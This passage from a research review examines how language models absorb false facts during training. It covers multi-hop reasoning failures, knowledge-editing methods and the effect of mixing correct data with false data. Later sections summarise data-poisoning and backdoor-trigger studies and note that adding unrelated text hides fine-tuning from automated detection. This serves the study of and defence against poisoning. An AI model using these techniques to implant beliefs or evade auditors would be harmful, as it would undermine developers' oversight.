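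Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o learned the separate facts, but their accuracy on two-hop questions was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where probabilities could be measured, the correct city was no more probable than a city from another question. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves a similar result for a simplified model, which can learn from separate examples that A leads to B and B leads to C but can't go directly from A to C.

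The model may fail because it finds Russ's spouse only after passing the layers that hold her birthplace, an explanation called "hopping too late." Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were placed in layers at random, about half of the pairs would still be in the right order, so accuracy should be above chance, but it isn't. They also trained the first fact only into layers 0 to 12 and the second only into layers 12 to 24, and the model still failed.

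Models did better in three other situations:

- **Both facts in one training document.** Accuracy rose above chance, but fell back to chance when facts about ten other chains separated the two.
- **Both facts in the prompt.** The model could combine them without further training, even among facts about ten other chains.
- **One new fact and one that the model already knew.** Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator. It answered about 20% of such questions, although it knew about 65% of the second facts.

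The last situation is closest to an ordinary false fact. A model taught that Berlin is the capital of France already knows which river flows through Berlin. These results suggest that, if asked which river flows through France's capital, the model would sometimes name Berlin's river even when answering immediately, but much less often than its knowledge would allow. It would be much less likely to combine two false facts learned from separate documents.

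### What written reasoning restores

All four models in Balesni and colleagues' experiment answered many of the two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps. Part of this success came from examples of written reasoning in the training data. When the experimenters removed these examples, Llama 3 8B could still recall the separate facts but was significantly worse at combining them in writing.

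Written reasoning restored less in a study whose training data had no such examples. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly didn't know. Chaining questions, such as which drug targets the protein found in embryos, required two of these facts in sequence. Intersection questions, such as which protein carries both of two drugs, asked what two things had in common. The answer to an intersection question was a word the model had already learned to give.

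Dai and colleagues also tried an intervention called self-patching. They copied the hidden state for the entity named in a question from one layer to another while the model was answering, choosing the layers that worked best. Nothing new entered the model, since the state came from the model's own processing of the same question. As a control, they inserted a state from an unrelated fact. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on biomedical facts were:

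| Condition | Chaining | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 12.4% | 77.4% |
| Written reasoning | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| Immediate answer, with a state from an unrelated fact | 19.4% | 89.0% |
| Immediate answer, with the model's own state moved | 50.4% | 95.6% |

The model recalled 99.6% of the separate facts, but even with written reasoning it was much less accurate on chaining questions. Written reasoning nearly halved its accuracy on intersection questions. The unrelated states, which serve as a control, account for more than half of the improvement on intersection questions but only 7 of the 38 points on chaining questions.

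As with Tian and Rizoiu's currency questions, a test that asks for immediate answers can miss consequences that appear in an ordinary conversation.

### Training on examples of reasoning

If a model can't use a new fact, one remedy is to train it on tasks that require that fact. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, based such tasks on an analysis of how models answer two-hop questions, such as what currency is used in the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In their account, early layers identify the country as France at the end of the phrase that describes it. Middle layers carry this information to the last token of the question, and later layers use it to find the currency.

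To test this, researchers replaced the representation of France at the last token with that of China and checked whether the answer changed to the renminbi. Replacing the entity in this way worked in 85% of cases in Llama-3-8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the relation, for example "currency" with "capital", worked in only about 56% and 55% of cases, so the account is better supported for entities than for relations.

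The bridge entity was often missing from the last token when models failed. In Llama-3-8B, Yao and colleagues detected it there in 68% of questions that the model answered correctly, but in 18% of questions whose bridge entity the model never used. In the second group, it first appeared around layer 21 of 32 on average, probably too late to be useful.

CaKE (circuit-aware knowledge editing) fine-tunes the model on plain statements of a new fact together with tasks that require using it. For example, if the new fact is that a person has become a citizen of Japan, one task describes a book that mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must identify the page that mentions that person's country. The tasks use arbitrary details like page numbers so that they don't give away the answers to the test questions. On one set of MQuAKE questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 61.4% correctly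 after CaKE and 24.9% after LoRA fine-tuning on the new facts alone. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 57.3% and 27.6%. Scores on four general tests hardly changed, though those tests may be a poor measure of changes to neighbouring facts.

MQuAKE mixes questions in which the new object is an intermediate step with questions in which it is the final answer. A model can answer the second kind by repeating the new object, so these results may not show that practice in reasoning lets a model use a new fact.

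### Where a model looks for the bridge entity

In November 2026, Shi used this distinction to argue for a different explanation, in which the model can still reason but fine-tuning stores the new fact in the wrong form. Suppose a model is fine-tuned to say that a person is a citizen of Japan, and is then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The model has to turn "the country of citizenship of" and the person's name into a hidden state that later steps can treat as Japan. Fine-tuning may teach the model to output the word "Japan" without producing that state.

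Shi first looked for the layers where the hidden state affects the answer. Shi ran the unedited model on the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and copied its hidden state for "Japan" into the end of the descriptive phrase in a two-hop question. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this worked in layers 2 to 10 and failed in late layers. Across the three models tested, copying the state at the best layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the country in the question gave 22–34%, so copying the state produced most of the gain that naming the country did.

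To find where the model stops using the phrase, Shi blocked later tokens from using it from a given layer onward. Blocking from layer 24 preserved 99% of the correct answers in Qwen2.5-7B, while blocking from early layers removed 40% to 48% of them in the three models. The model therefore starts to use the bridge entity in its early to middle layers and continues until about layer 24.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the hidden state in these layers was still wrong. Shi measured its distance from the model's hidden state when it reads the new entity's name, where zero is a perfect match. At layer 24, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after plain fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE. Both kinds of training taught the model to state the new fact, but neither brought the hidden state closer to the one for the new entity.

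Substituting the new entity's state for the bridge largely repaired the failure. On fill-in-the-blank versions of 213 questions that pass through the new object, Qwen2.5-7B models fine-tuned in various ways answered 21% to 28% correctly before the substitution and 54% to 55% after it. Substituting the state of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

### A loss term for the bridge

Shi turned this finding into a training method called read-equivalent writing, or LEGIBLE. Let d(s) be a phrase that describes the answer through the subject s, such as "the country of citizenship of s". Let h_t(d(s)) be the edited model's hidden state at the end of this phrase in layer t, and e_t(o) the original model's state when it reads the new object o in "This is about o". The new loss term is the squared distance between them, relative to the size of the target:

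L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

A second term, L_keep, applies the same kind of penalty to three other subjects of the relation, but its target is the state that each one had before the edit. The full loss is

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep),

where L_LM is the usual next-word loss on the new fact and its paraphrases, and w = 3. For Qwen2.5-7B, t is layer 24. The method needs no two-hop questions.

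The table gives Shi's results for Qwen2.5-7B. The neighbour and unrelated columns show how many of the original model's correct answers stayed correct. Before editing, the model answered 54% of the pass-through questions correctly with the original facts.

| Method | Pass-through questions | Neighbours | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE | 27% | 39% | 82% |
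| Training on the model's own multi-hop questions | 34% | 43% | 79% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 98% | 99% |
| Read-equivalent writing | 71% | 66% | 92% |

The model used its new facts more often than the old ones. Part of the 71% comes from lenient scoring, which accepts the right answer anywhere in a short output. When Shi also required the answer to appear in the first clause and rejected outputs that named the bridge or the old answer, the scores fell to 50% for read-equivalent writing, 35% for the original model and 15% for plain fine-tuning, but their order did not change.

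The other models improved too. Accuracy on pass-through questions rose from 30% to 62% in Llama-3-8B, from 30% to 63% in Qwen3-8B, and from 38% to 78% in Qwen2.5-14B. On a version of Balesni and colleagues' test that pairs an invented fact with a real one, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%. It answered 67% of questions correctly when they named the real entity.

The better result for neighbours comes from L_keep. In an earlier version of the method, L_read alone left 32% of neighbour answers correct, fewer than CaKE did, and adding L_keep raised this to 47%. Making a fact easier to use therefore doesn't stop it from damaging similar facts. The final version still lost a third of the neighbour answers. However, on a separate set of cases, protecting 30 other subjects instead of three raised the share retained from 64% to 80%.

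AlphaEdit damaged far fewer neighbours and still did well when the question named the edited subject. But when the edited fact came second in the chain, the question didn't name its subject, and the model had to infer it from the first fact. The model answered only 9% of these questions correctly after AlphaEdit, compared with 82% after read-equivalent writing.

### Whether models need practice in reasoning

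Yao and colleagues' results suggest that models need examples of reasoning, while Shi's suggest that such examples add little. Part of the conflict comes from their different baselines. Shi's plain fine-tuning trained on each new fact and six paraphrases of it, and reached 71% on two-hop MQuAKE questions of both kinds, close to CaKE's 75%. Yao and colleagues' LoRA baseline trained only on the raw facts. Some of CaKE's advantage over that baseline may therefore come from training on more wordings of each fact rather than from practice in reasoning.

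On pass-through questions, which are the better test, CaKE did no better than plain fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B (27% against 30%) and only slightly better in Llama-3-8B (34% against 30%). Similarly, in Balesni and colleagues' experiment, hundreds of worked two-hop examples didn't help models combine other pairs of new facts without writing out their reasoning.

Shi also explains why an earlier attempt to repair the bridge failed. Balesni and colleagues had tried one loss that pushed the hidden state towards the output embedding of the bridge entity's name and another that pushed it towards the name's input embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word before the first layer, but neither helped. Shi changed the target of the new loss while keeping its position, layer and weight fixed. On Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, output embeddings gave 22% to 23% and input embeddings 25% to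 27%, compared with 62% to 71% for the hidden state the model has when it reads the name.

This is good evidence that reasoning examples aren't necessary, but weaker evidence that they can't work. The comparison method in Shi's table used about five self-generated questions per edit. The models in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* did well after training on stories too, though their score doesn't separate the two kinds of two-hop question. Enough varied practice might itself produce a bridge the model can use.

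Shi thinks the original model fails on pass-through questions for the same reason. When Shi used the new loss to retrain the model on facts it already knew, accuracy on other two-hop questions about the same bridge entities rose from 75% to 89%. Plain fine-tuning on the same text lowered accuracy to 57%.

Tests of Dai and colleagues' remedy make it harder to settle on one account. They trained a middle layer to match a later layer's state for the subject, and accuracy on chaining questions nearly doubled in two Qwen2.5 models. In Shi's tests on MQuAKE, the same method scored 23% on pass-through questions, below plain fine-tuning, and preserved only 16% of neighbour answers. Dai and colleagues trained models on facts that were new to them, while Shi replaced facts the models had already learned, so a remedy for one problem may not work for the other.

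### What changing a hidden state can prove

Replacing a hidden state can provide stronger evidence about cause than a correlation like GradSim, because if the answer changes, the replaced state can affect that answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a convincing explanation needs several kinds of intervention. Restoring a state should bring the behaviour back, removing it should stop the behaviour, and both effects should hold for new examples.

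Shi's experiments meet much of this standard. Inserting the new entity improved the answers, while inserting an unrelated one didn't. Putting the old entity back into models trained with the new loss lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%. Changing the bridge state can therefore make the answers better or worse.

The main danger of replacing a model's internal state is that the model may then do something it would never do on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a small network in which an artificial change flips the decision only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input. The experiment therefore appears to reveal a cause that plays no part in how the network normally works. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a similar problem in which replacing only part of a state can activate an otherwise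 inactive pathway.

Shi replaced whole states with ones that the model had produced at the same layer for a real sentence, which reduces the risk of giving a layer a state it would never normally receive. Dai and colleagues moved states between layers, so a middle layer could receive such a state. Their unrelated-state control shows that these disturbances can raise accuracy by themselves but explain only a small part of the improvement on chaining questions.

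Even a clean substitution doesn't show why the state was wrong, because inserting "Japan" gives the model the result of the first step and so would repair almost any failure up to that point. The same substitution gave 68% in the unedited Qwen2.5-7B but only 54% to 55% after fine-tuning, which suggests that training also did some damage to the second step.

The new loss provides separate evidence because it improves answers without any intervention during the test. But it was applied to facts that someone had chosen and marked, with one sentence and six paraphrases for each. False text in a training collection comes without this added loss, though it may be far more varied. Measuring the bridge in a model trained on thousands of synthetic documents would show whether varied text alone can produce a state the model can use.

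## Correct data mixed into the same training run

False text in a real training collection usually has a lot of correct text around it. Some of it may state the true version of the same fact, and most of the rest will have nothing to do with that fact. Developers can also add correct text deliberately, to dilute any false text that their filters missed. How much this helps depends on what the added text is about. If the false text says that Berlin is the capital of France, there are four kinds to consider:

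| Added data | Example |
|---|---|
| True statements of the same fact | The capital of France is Paris |
| Other true facts about the subject | France uses the euro |
| Facts the model already knows | Mount Everest is the highest mountain on Earth |
| Unrelated text | A web page about repairing bicycles |

Only the first kind of correct data contradicts the false text. The other three can at most make the false fact harder to learn or limit the damage to other answers. The third kind means facts that experimenters choose because the model knows them, whatever their subject. The kinds overlap, because a model probably knows, for example, which currency France uses.

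### True statements of the same fact

Churina and colleagues ran the most direct test of the first kind. They collected well-established facts from general knowledge, mathematics, chemistry and translation, and paired each with one plausible false answer. In the false versions, the tiger is the fastest animal, Marseille is the capital of France and gold has atomic number 78. They wrote both versions in several styles, including news articles, encyclopedia entries and forum posts.

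The training used 52 of these facts and four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model had about 12,000 steps of continued pretraining with four texts per step, or roughly 900 texts per fact. All the texts were about these facts. The poison ratio was 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%.

At a ratio of 10%, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. The rate rose to 27–33% at a ratio of 50%, and to more than 55% at 90% and 100%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives a rate above 55% for all ratios from 50% upwards, but the detailed results don't support this at 50%.

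### What a model that copied frequencies would do

These rates are easier to judge next to a model that has no preference for the truth and only reproduces the frequencies in its training text. At a poison ratio of ρ, such a model gives the false answer with probability ρ. Its ΔLL, the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one, is

log [(1 − ρ) / ρ].

At a ratio of 10%, this is log 9, or about +2.2. At 50% it is zero, and at 90% it is −2.2.

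The comparison leaves out the 25% to 35% of measured answers that matched neither version, because a copying model doesn't produce such answers. Without them, the false share at a ratio of 50% is between 27/75 (36%) and 33/65 (51%). The table applies the same calculation to the other ratios. Its last column gives the average margin in the 3-billion-weight model at the end of training, based on only the first token of each answer.

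| Poison ratio | False answers if copying | False share of clear answers | Margin if copying | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 7–14% | +2.2 | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 50% | 36–51% | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 73–98% | −2.2 | −4.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 73–98% | No lower limit | −7.3 |

The models gave true and false answers roughly in proportion to how often each appeared in the new text, as they would if they were copying it. This is discouraging, because most of these facts had appeared many times in their original training data. If that earlier training had counted for much, the true answer should have been well ahead when half the new texts were true, but it was ahead only slightly, if at all. Even with nine true texts for every false one, the models still gave some false answers.

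A model that always gave the more common answer would never give the false answer at a ratio of 10% and would always give it at 90%. The measured margins lean slightly this way, favouring the majority version more strongly than copying would at both ratios. But the margins are rough, varying by about 3 to 6 units between questions. The average was also +0.5 near the start of the all-false run, before the false text could have had much effect. The lean towards the false answer at 50% may therefore come more from the measure than from the models.

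Tian and Rizoiu's results on capitals fit the same account, since a model that copies its training data prefers the false capital in a direct comparison as soon as false statements outnumber true ones. Their two smallest models preferred the false capital in about half of these comparisons when false statements barely outnumbered true ones, and in all of them when there were about twice as many false statements as true ones.

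In Churina and colleagues' models, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised or date-specific ones. Peng and colleagues found the reverse, with facts about obscure topics shifting more than facts about famous ones. All 52 facts in Churina and colleagues' study were fairly well known, so the two studies may cover different parts of the range from famous to obscure.

### Effects beyond the false answers

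Churina and colleagues report severe drops in scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The 3-billion-weight model's average score fell from 52.9% to between 36.7% and 40.8%, depending on the poison ratio. The 7-billion-weight model's fell from 57.9% to between 30.9% and 36.5%. The researchers attribute these losses to the false content.

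It is doubtful that the false text caused these losses. A 3-billion-parameter control model, trained the same way but without false text, lost 15 to 17 percentage points by its later checkpoints, while the poisoned models of that size lost 12 to 16 on average. The losses also didn't grow with the poison ratio. In the larger model, the average loss was 26.5 points at 10% and 21.4 points at 100%. Training only on short texts about 52 facts is a more likely cause, but the larger model had no control that could confirm this.

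On a test of formal logic, the larger model's score rose from 47.2% to between 73% and 81%, while the smaller one's fell from 86.0% to about 80%. The larger model, which has 7 billion weights, started so far behind that it probably had some trouble with the test's format, which the training may have happened to fix. Scores for truthfulness and harmlessness mostly stayed close to their starting points.

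Correct answers also became less common when the questions were in Russian, but the models tended to give unclear answers instead of the false answer they gave in English. The training had weakened the true fact in both languages and established the false one mainly in English. The claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted carried over to Russian much better, perhaps because their model was ten times larger or their documents gave a fuller account of each claim.

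The experimenters also asked models to explain their false answers. After 100 to 300 steps, the explanations were fluent and consistent with the falsehood. One model wrote that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". The prompt contained the false answer, so this shows that the model could defend the claim, but not that it would use it unprompted. After more than 1,000 steps, the models still gave false answers, but their explanations often degenerated into repetition. One model named Marseille as the capital of France and then asked for tips for a long weekend there, like the forum posts in its training text.

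In the 36-layer, 3-billion-weight model, the preference for false answers appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36 when the poison ratio was 50% or more. Replacing the hidden state at the end of the question with one from an unpoisoned model restored up to 56.8% of the correct preferences, and worked best in the last eight layers. Churina and colleagues conclude that training on false data mainly disrupts the late stage, where the model settles on an answer. However, by that stage the hidden state already contains most of the answer, so replacing it is close to replacing the output. The preference measure also averaged near zero in the middle layers, even early in training, so it couldn't have shown much damage there.

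The main test for each of these facts was a direct question. Nobody has measured whether true statements in the mixture also protect the model's answers to questions that depend on these facts, such as which river flows through the capital.

### Scattered errors and a single repeated one

Each fact in that experiment had only one false answer. Mistakes in real text may disagree with each other, with one page giving Berlin as the capital of France, another Lyon and a third Geneva. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether such disagreement makes mistakes less harmful. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the text and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

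The main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)],

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take.

Comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one doesn't have this property. If half of all statements name Paris as the capital and the rest are split evenly among five other cities, a copying model gives Paris 50% and each other city 10%. Paris then wins every pairwise comparison, although the model has no preference for truth. In Krestnikov's 86-million-weight model, the correct solution won 87.4% of pairwise comparisons against random errors, but its share of the probability was only 59.0%.

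| Measure | Random errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct share, 86 million weights | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Correct share, 418 million to 3.08 billion weights | 54.5–56.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| Problems solved when writing an answer, 86 million weights | 52.8% | 35.5% |

The models therefore had a modest preference for the correct solution over scattered errors, but none over a consistent false rule. The 48.8% is slightly below half mainly because the false solutions were shorter. The preference over scattered errors remained when there were four different errors for each correct solution. Copying the training frequencies would have given the correct solution 20% of the probability, and it received 36.1%. The correct solution did much worse when a single false rule outnumbered it. The models preferred the rule's answer in 72% of comparisons when the rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and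 in 90% when it supplied 80%.

An earlier version of the paper explained this by compression, arguing that a model needs less capacity to store one rule than many unrelated mistakes. Two experiments designed to confirm this explanation failed to, and the revised version withdraws it. In a later experiment, the result depended on whether the model could predict the error. When a visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the correct share fell to between 43% and 45%. A false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem was an exception, with a correct share of 55.6%. So it isn't yet clear which properties of a false rule help it withstand correct data in the same training run.

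These models started with no knowledge, and most of the evidence concerns arithmetic and algebra. One test used something closer to false facts. It replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, always changing "Paris" to "Tokyo", for example. Models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs preferred the originals in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so here too they did not favor the correct version when the false one was consistent. Peng and colleagues similarly found that one repeated error did more harm than random ones.

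True statements in the training data should protect a model better against independent mistakes than against a consistent error, such as a false claim that many sites copy from each other. Independent mistakes divide the remaining probability among different wrong answers, so the correct answer can remain the most probable even if the model has no preference for truth.

### Other true facts about the subject

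No published experiment appears to test directly how adding true statements about a subject's other attributes changes the effect of training on a false one. Researchers could train one model only on text that gives France a false capital, and another on the same text plus true statements about France's currency, language and rivers. They could then compare the two models' answers about the capital and about France in general.

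Some experiments include roughly this kind of data in every training run, so their results can't show whether it helped. All of Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire models trained on true passages about the wider police action. In their study of popular facts, Zhang and colleagues mixed in neutral facts from distant parts of their graph, and about 36% of the connected facts that a model had answered correctly still became wrong. They didn't train a version without the neutral facts, in which more answers might have become wrong.

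Zhang and colleagues tested a more selective remedy. Their method, PopAnchor, holds the model to its original answers on a small set of popular facts during the update. This reduced the number of correct answers the model lost, and worked better than choosing facts similar to the changed one. If that holds more widely, facts about France may not be the best ones to add to limit spillover overall. They may still be the best protection for other answers about France, though this benefit would barely change an average across all topics.

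*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports an analogous case. The data used to turn the Tülu 3 models into assistants included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, each followed by a correction. Models trained on this data also began to reject true premises, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Adding questions with true premises and correct answers reduced the problem, as did removing the examples that had caused it. The added questions were of the same sort as the originals but didn't contradict anything in the original data. The model seems to have learned from them when not to reject a premise. True facts about France might similarly limit how far training on a false capital affects related answers, but learning a single fact is different from learning a general habit, and this experiment tested only the habit.

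### Facts the model already knows

For the third kind, the best evidence comes from training on new facts that are true. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts that it didn't know. For each new fact, they added no known facts, one or ten. They then retested the model on about 21,000 questions and counted how often its knowledge of a fact got worse, for example from always answering correctly to only sometimes:

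| New facts | No known facts | One per new fact | Ten per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.4% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 24.5% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| 50 | 14.8% | 13.8% | 16.0% |
| 100 | 17.2% | 15.1% | 18.1% |
| 500 | 19.5% | 19.1% | 21.3% |
| 3,000 | 23.5% | 20.2% | 14.9% |

Adding one known fact per new fact reduced the damage in five of the table's six rows, usually by a few points at most, while adding ten increased it in four. These results support a weaker claim than that of Pletenev and colleagues, who call the addition of known facts a winning strategy. Part of the reduction in the best-looking result, 14.9% with 3,000 new facts, probably came from the model learning less. With ten known facts for each new one, it learned only 48% of the new facts, compared with 98% when it trained on them alone.

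The known facts reduced one obvious form of spillover. After learning ten new facts without any known ones, the model began giving the same few answers to many questions. One answer, the French town of Alençon, appeared 9,393 times. The number of different answers fell from about 48,000 to 23,000, but only to about 37,000 when training included ten known facts per new fact.

Adding known facts to the training data did not preserve the model's tendency to decline questions it could not answer. The original model declined about 15% of the questions, while nearly every version trained on a mixture of new and known facts almost never declined. Using ten known facts per new fact also markedly lowered the score on the general test MMLU.

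The known facts came from across the test set and a trivia collection. Pletenev and colleagues suggest that facts with the same relation as the new ones might work better, but they do not test this. It is plausible because Shi protected neighbour answers by using other subjects of the edited relation.

Because the new facts were true and unfamiliar, they didn't have to replace anything the model had already learned. The results provide some evidence about how to limit damage to other answers, but little about whether training on known facts would stop a model from learning the wrong capital for a country.

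### Unrelated text

Unrelated text is the least connected to the false fact, but mixing it in can reduce both spillover and belief in that fact. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models that had learned false claims from synthetic documents. They gave the original and trained models the same ordinary web text and compared their hidden states over the first few tokens. The difference contained information about the training topic, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When they amplified this difference in a model trained on false baking advice, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about the science of baking cakes.

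The likely reason is that every training document shared a topic. A model can then lower its error by always assuming that topic, whatever text it is given. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from the hidden states, the models predicted their training documents worse. Two of the three models tested also predicted ordinary text better, and the third gave no clear result. Mixing web pages into the training data removes the advantage of always assuming the topic.

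One experiment tested this by adding up to 80,000 web texts to 40,000 synthetic documents, using three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Adding one web text for every ten synthetic documents already weakened the traces considerably. With two web texts per synthetic document, amplifying the difference had little more effect than in an ordinary model.

Belief in the false claims also fell, much more in Llama 3.2 1B than in the other two models. The number of false documents stayed the same, so the web text must have weakened what the models learned from them. Peng and colleagues' Wikipedia text had a similar effect. But adding web text does not always stop a model from learning false claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted most of theirs despite mixing in as many web pages as synthetic documents.

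Mixing in unrelated text also makes the training harder to detect. Before any mixing, an automated investigator with access to the traces identified the general topic of the training in 91% of 33 models, some of which were trained on things other than false facts. With equal amounts of synthetic and web text, its average grade fell below the level for a correct topic. A developer who adds unrelated text may therefore weaken the model's false belief somewhat while making it much harder to detect.

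### When the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

So far, added text has mostly weakened the false fact or left it unchanged. Research on triggers suggests that clean data can have much less effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on up to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The share of poisoned text hardly mattered, and the same was true when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model.

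This finding has limits even for triggers. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) used a different behaviour and measured it after several stages of later training. When poisoned text made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found that models predict clean text steadily worse as the share of poisoned text rises, though they did not test particular facts.

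A more basic reason the number 250 doesn't transfer to false facts is that trigger phrases are rare by design. A model can train on billions of clean tokens without ever seeing the trigger followed by a normal continuation. But a false statement about the capital of France begins with the same words as the true ones, and each true statement trains the model towards Paris.

Larger collections also contain more true statements. In an invented example, a collection of 6 billion tokens states a fact correctly 1,000 times, and a similar collection of 260 billion tokens does so about 43,000 times. If each also contained 250 false statements, these would make up 20% of all statements of the fact in the smaller collection and 0.6% in the larger one. If models roughly copy frequencies, the false statements would have far less effect in the larger collection.

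Churina and colleagues' runs allow a partial check, although their design changes the number of false texts and the poison ratio together. In the 3-billion-weight model, the average margin reached −4.8 after 1,161 steps of training on only false text. The run with a 10% poison ratio lasted 11,310 steps, so it included about 1,131 steps' worth of false text, but it ended with a margin between +3 and +4. The model also trained on true text therefore still had a margin in favour of the truth after nearly the same amount of false text. Some of this difference may come from the spacing between false texts, since a model partly forgets one before training on the next. Holding the number of false texts fixed and adding either true statements or unrelated text would separate the effect of the true statements from that of spacing.

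An obscure fact may be more like a trigger. If the clean text never mentions a small company's founding year, adding more of it will not contradict a false year. The number of false statements would then matter more than their share of the collection, which would fit Peng and colleagues' finding that models adopted false details about rare topics more readily.

### When clean examples strengthen an effect

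Adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on lists of numbers generated by a copy of the same model that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list came from a user with the same name. Training on these lists alone never made the model answer in German. When the training also included ordinary lists for users with other names, the model answered in German in up to 72% of tests that mentioned the original name, and never in the other tests. Longer training on the original lists didn't have this effect.

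Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the first set of lists, the name and the task always appear together, so the training data doesn't show which of them the German depends on. The model associates the German mostly with the task, so no German appears in conversations that don't involve number lists. The clean lists have the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The effect also appeared with other behaviours, including misaligned answers, and in a small image classifier. It was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones.

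If a false fact has no trigger, clean examples can't show the model when to give the false answer. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Clean examples also contradict a false fact that has no trigger. An ordinary list for another user doesn't contradict the poisoned list, because each can be right for its own user. But "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin" can't both be right, and if nothing else distinguishes the two sentences, a model can only divide its probability between them.

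In real text, true and false claims often differ in other ways too. False claims may come mostly from certain sites or appear in a certain style, which could act as an accidental trigger. A model might then learn to give the true answer when writing like an encyclopedia and the false one when writing like a conspiracy forum. Adding more encyclopedia text would strengthen that association and make the model's ordinary answer look safe. Churina and colleagues wrote their true and false texts in the same five styles, so their models had no such cue to learn.

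## Correct data added after the false fact is learned

Developers may discover a false fact only after training has finished. Retraining a large model without the false text is expensive, so they would probably train the existing model further. Tian and Rizoiu tested two kinds of further training on their capital models. Correction uses true statements of the affected facts. Replay uses other text that leaves those facts out, to test whether a false fact fades without correction.

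### Replay leaves the false answers in place

One experiment started from Qwen2.5-1.5B models that had been trained on about twice as many false statements as true ones about the affected capitals. The replay text repeated 120 geography statements about other countries over 2,048 training updates. The models began 121 of 165 answers with the false capital before replay and 146 afterwards, and the number rose in all three runs.

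The rise may come more from the form of the answers than from the false fact. Training on short geography statements could make a model more likely to reply with a place name, whatever it has learned about the capital. Written answers in this experiment were easy to disturb. On two kinds of open question, clean control models ranked the true capital higher in 64 of 66 comparisons, but they began only 15 of 66 answers with it. Another 39 answers began with a statement about a different country.

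Replay with new background text didn't remove the false answers either. After 128,000 tokens of it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still gave the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences, and Gemma-2-9B-it in all 12. With correction, both models gave the true capital in all 12. After training on another 512,000 tokens that didn't mention the affected countries, neither gave a false capital in 48 factual tests. The corrected answers seem to last, though there was only one run per model.

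### How long false facts survive other training

The persistence of false facts under replay is consistent with an earlier paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), which used an early, much smaller version of the Outlandish texts. PaLM-8B was shown a passage that contradicted common knowledge, in 200 different wordings, while it was also training on ordinary instructions. The model still recalled the passage's keywords 10,000 steps after the last version. Ten presentations were enough for it to recall some of them. It much more quickly forgot ordinary passages with the same keywords and passages with the words in random order.

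Each step used two examples, so 10,000 steps covered about 20,000 examples, far fewer than in pretraining. The result is therefore better evidence about a round of fine-tuning than about a long training run.

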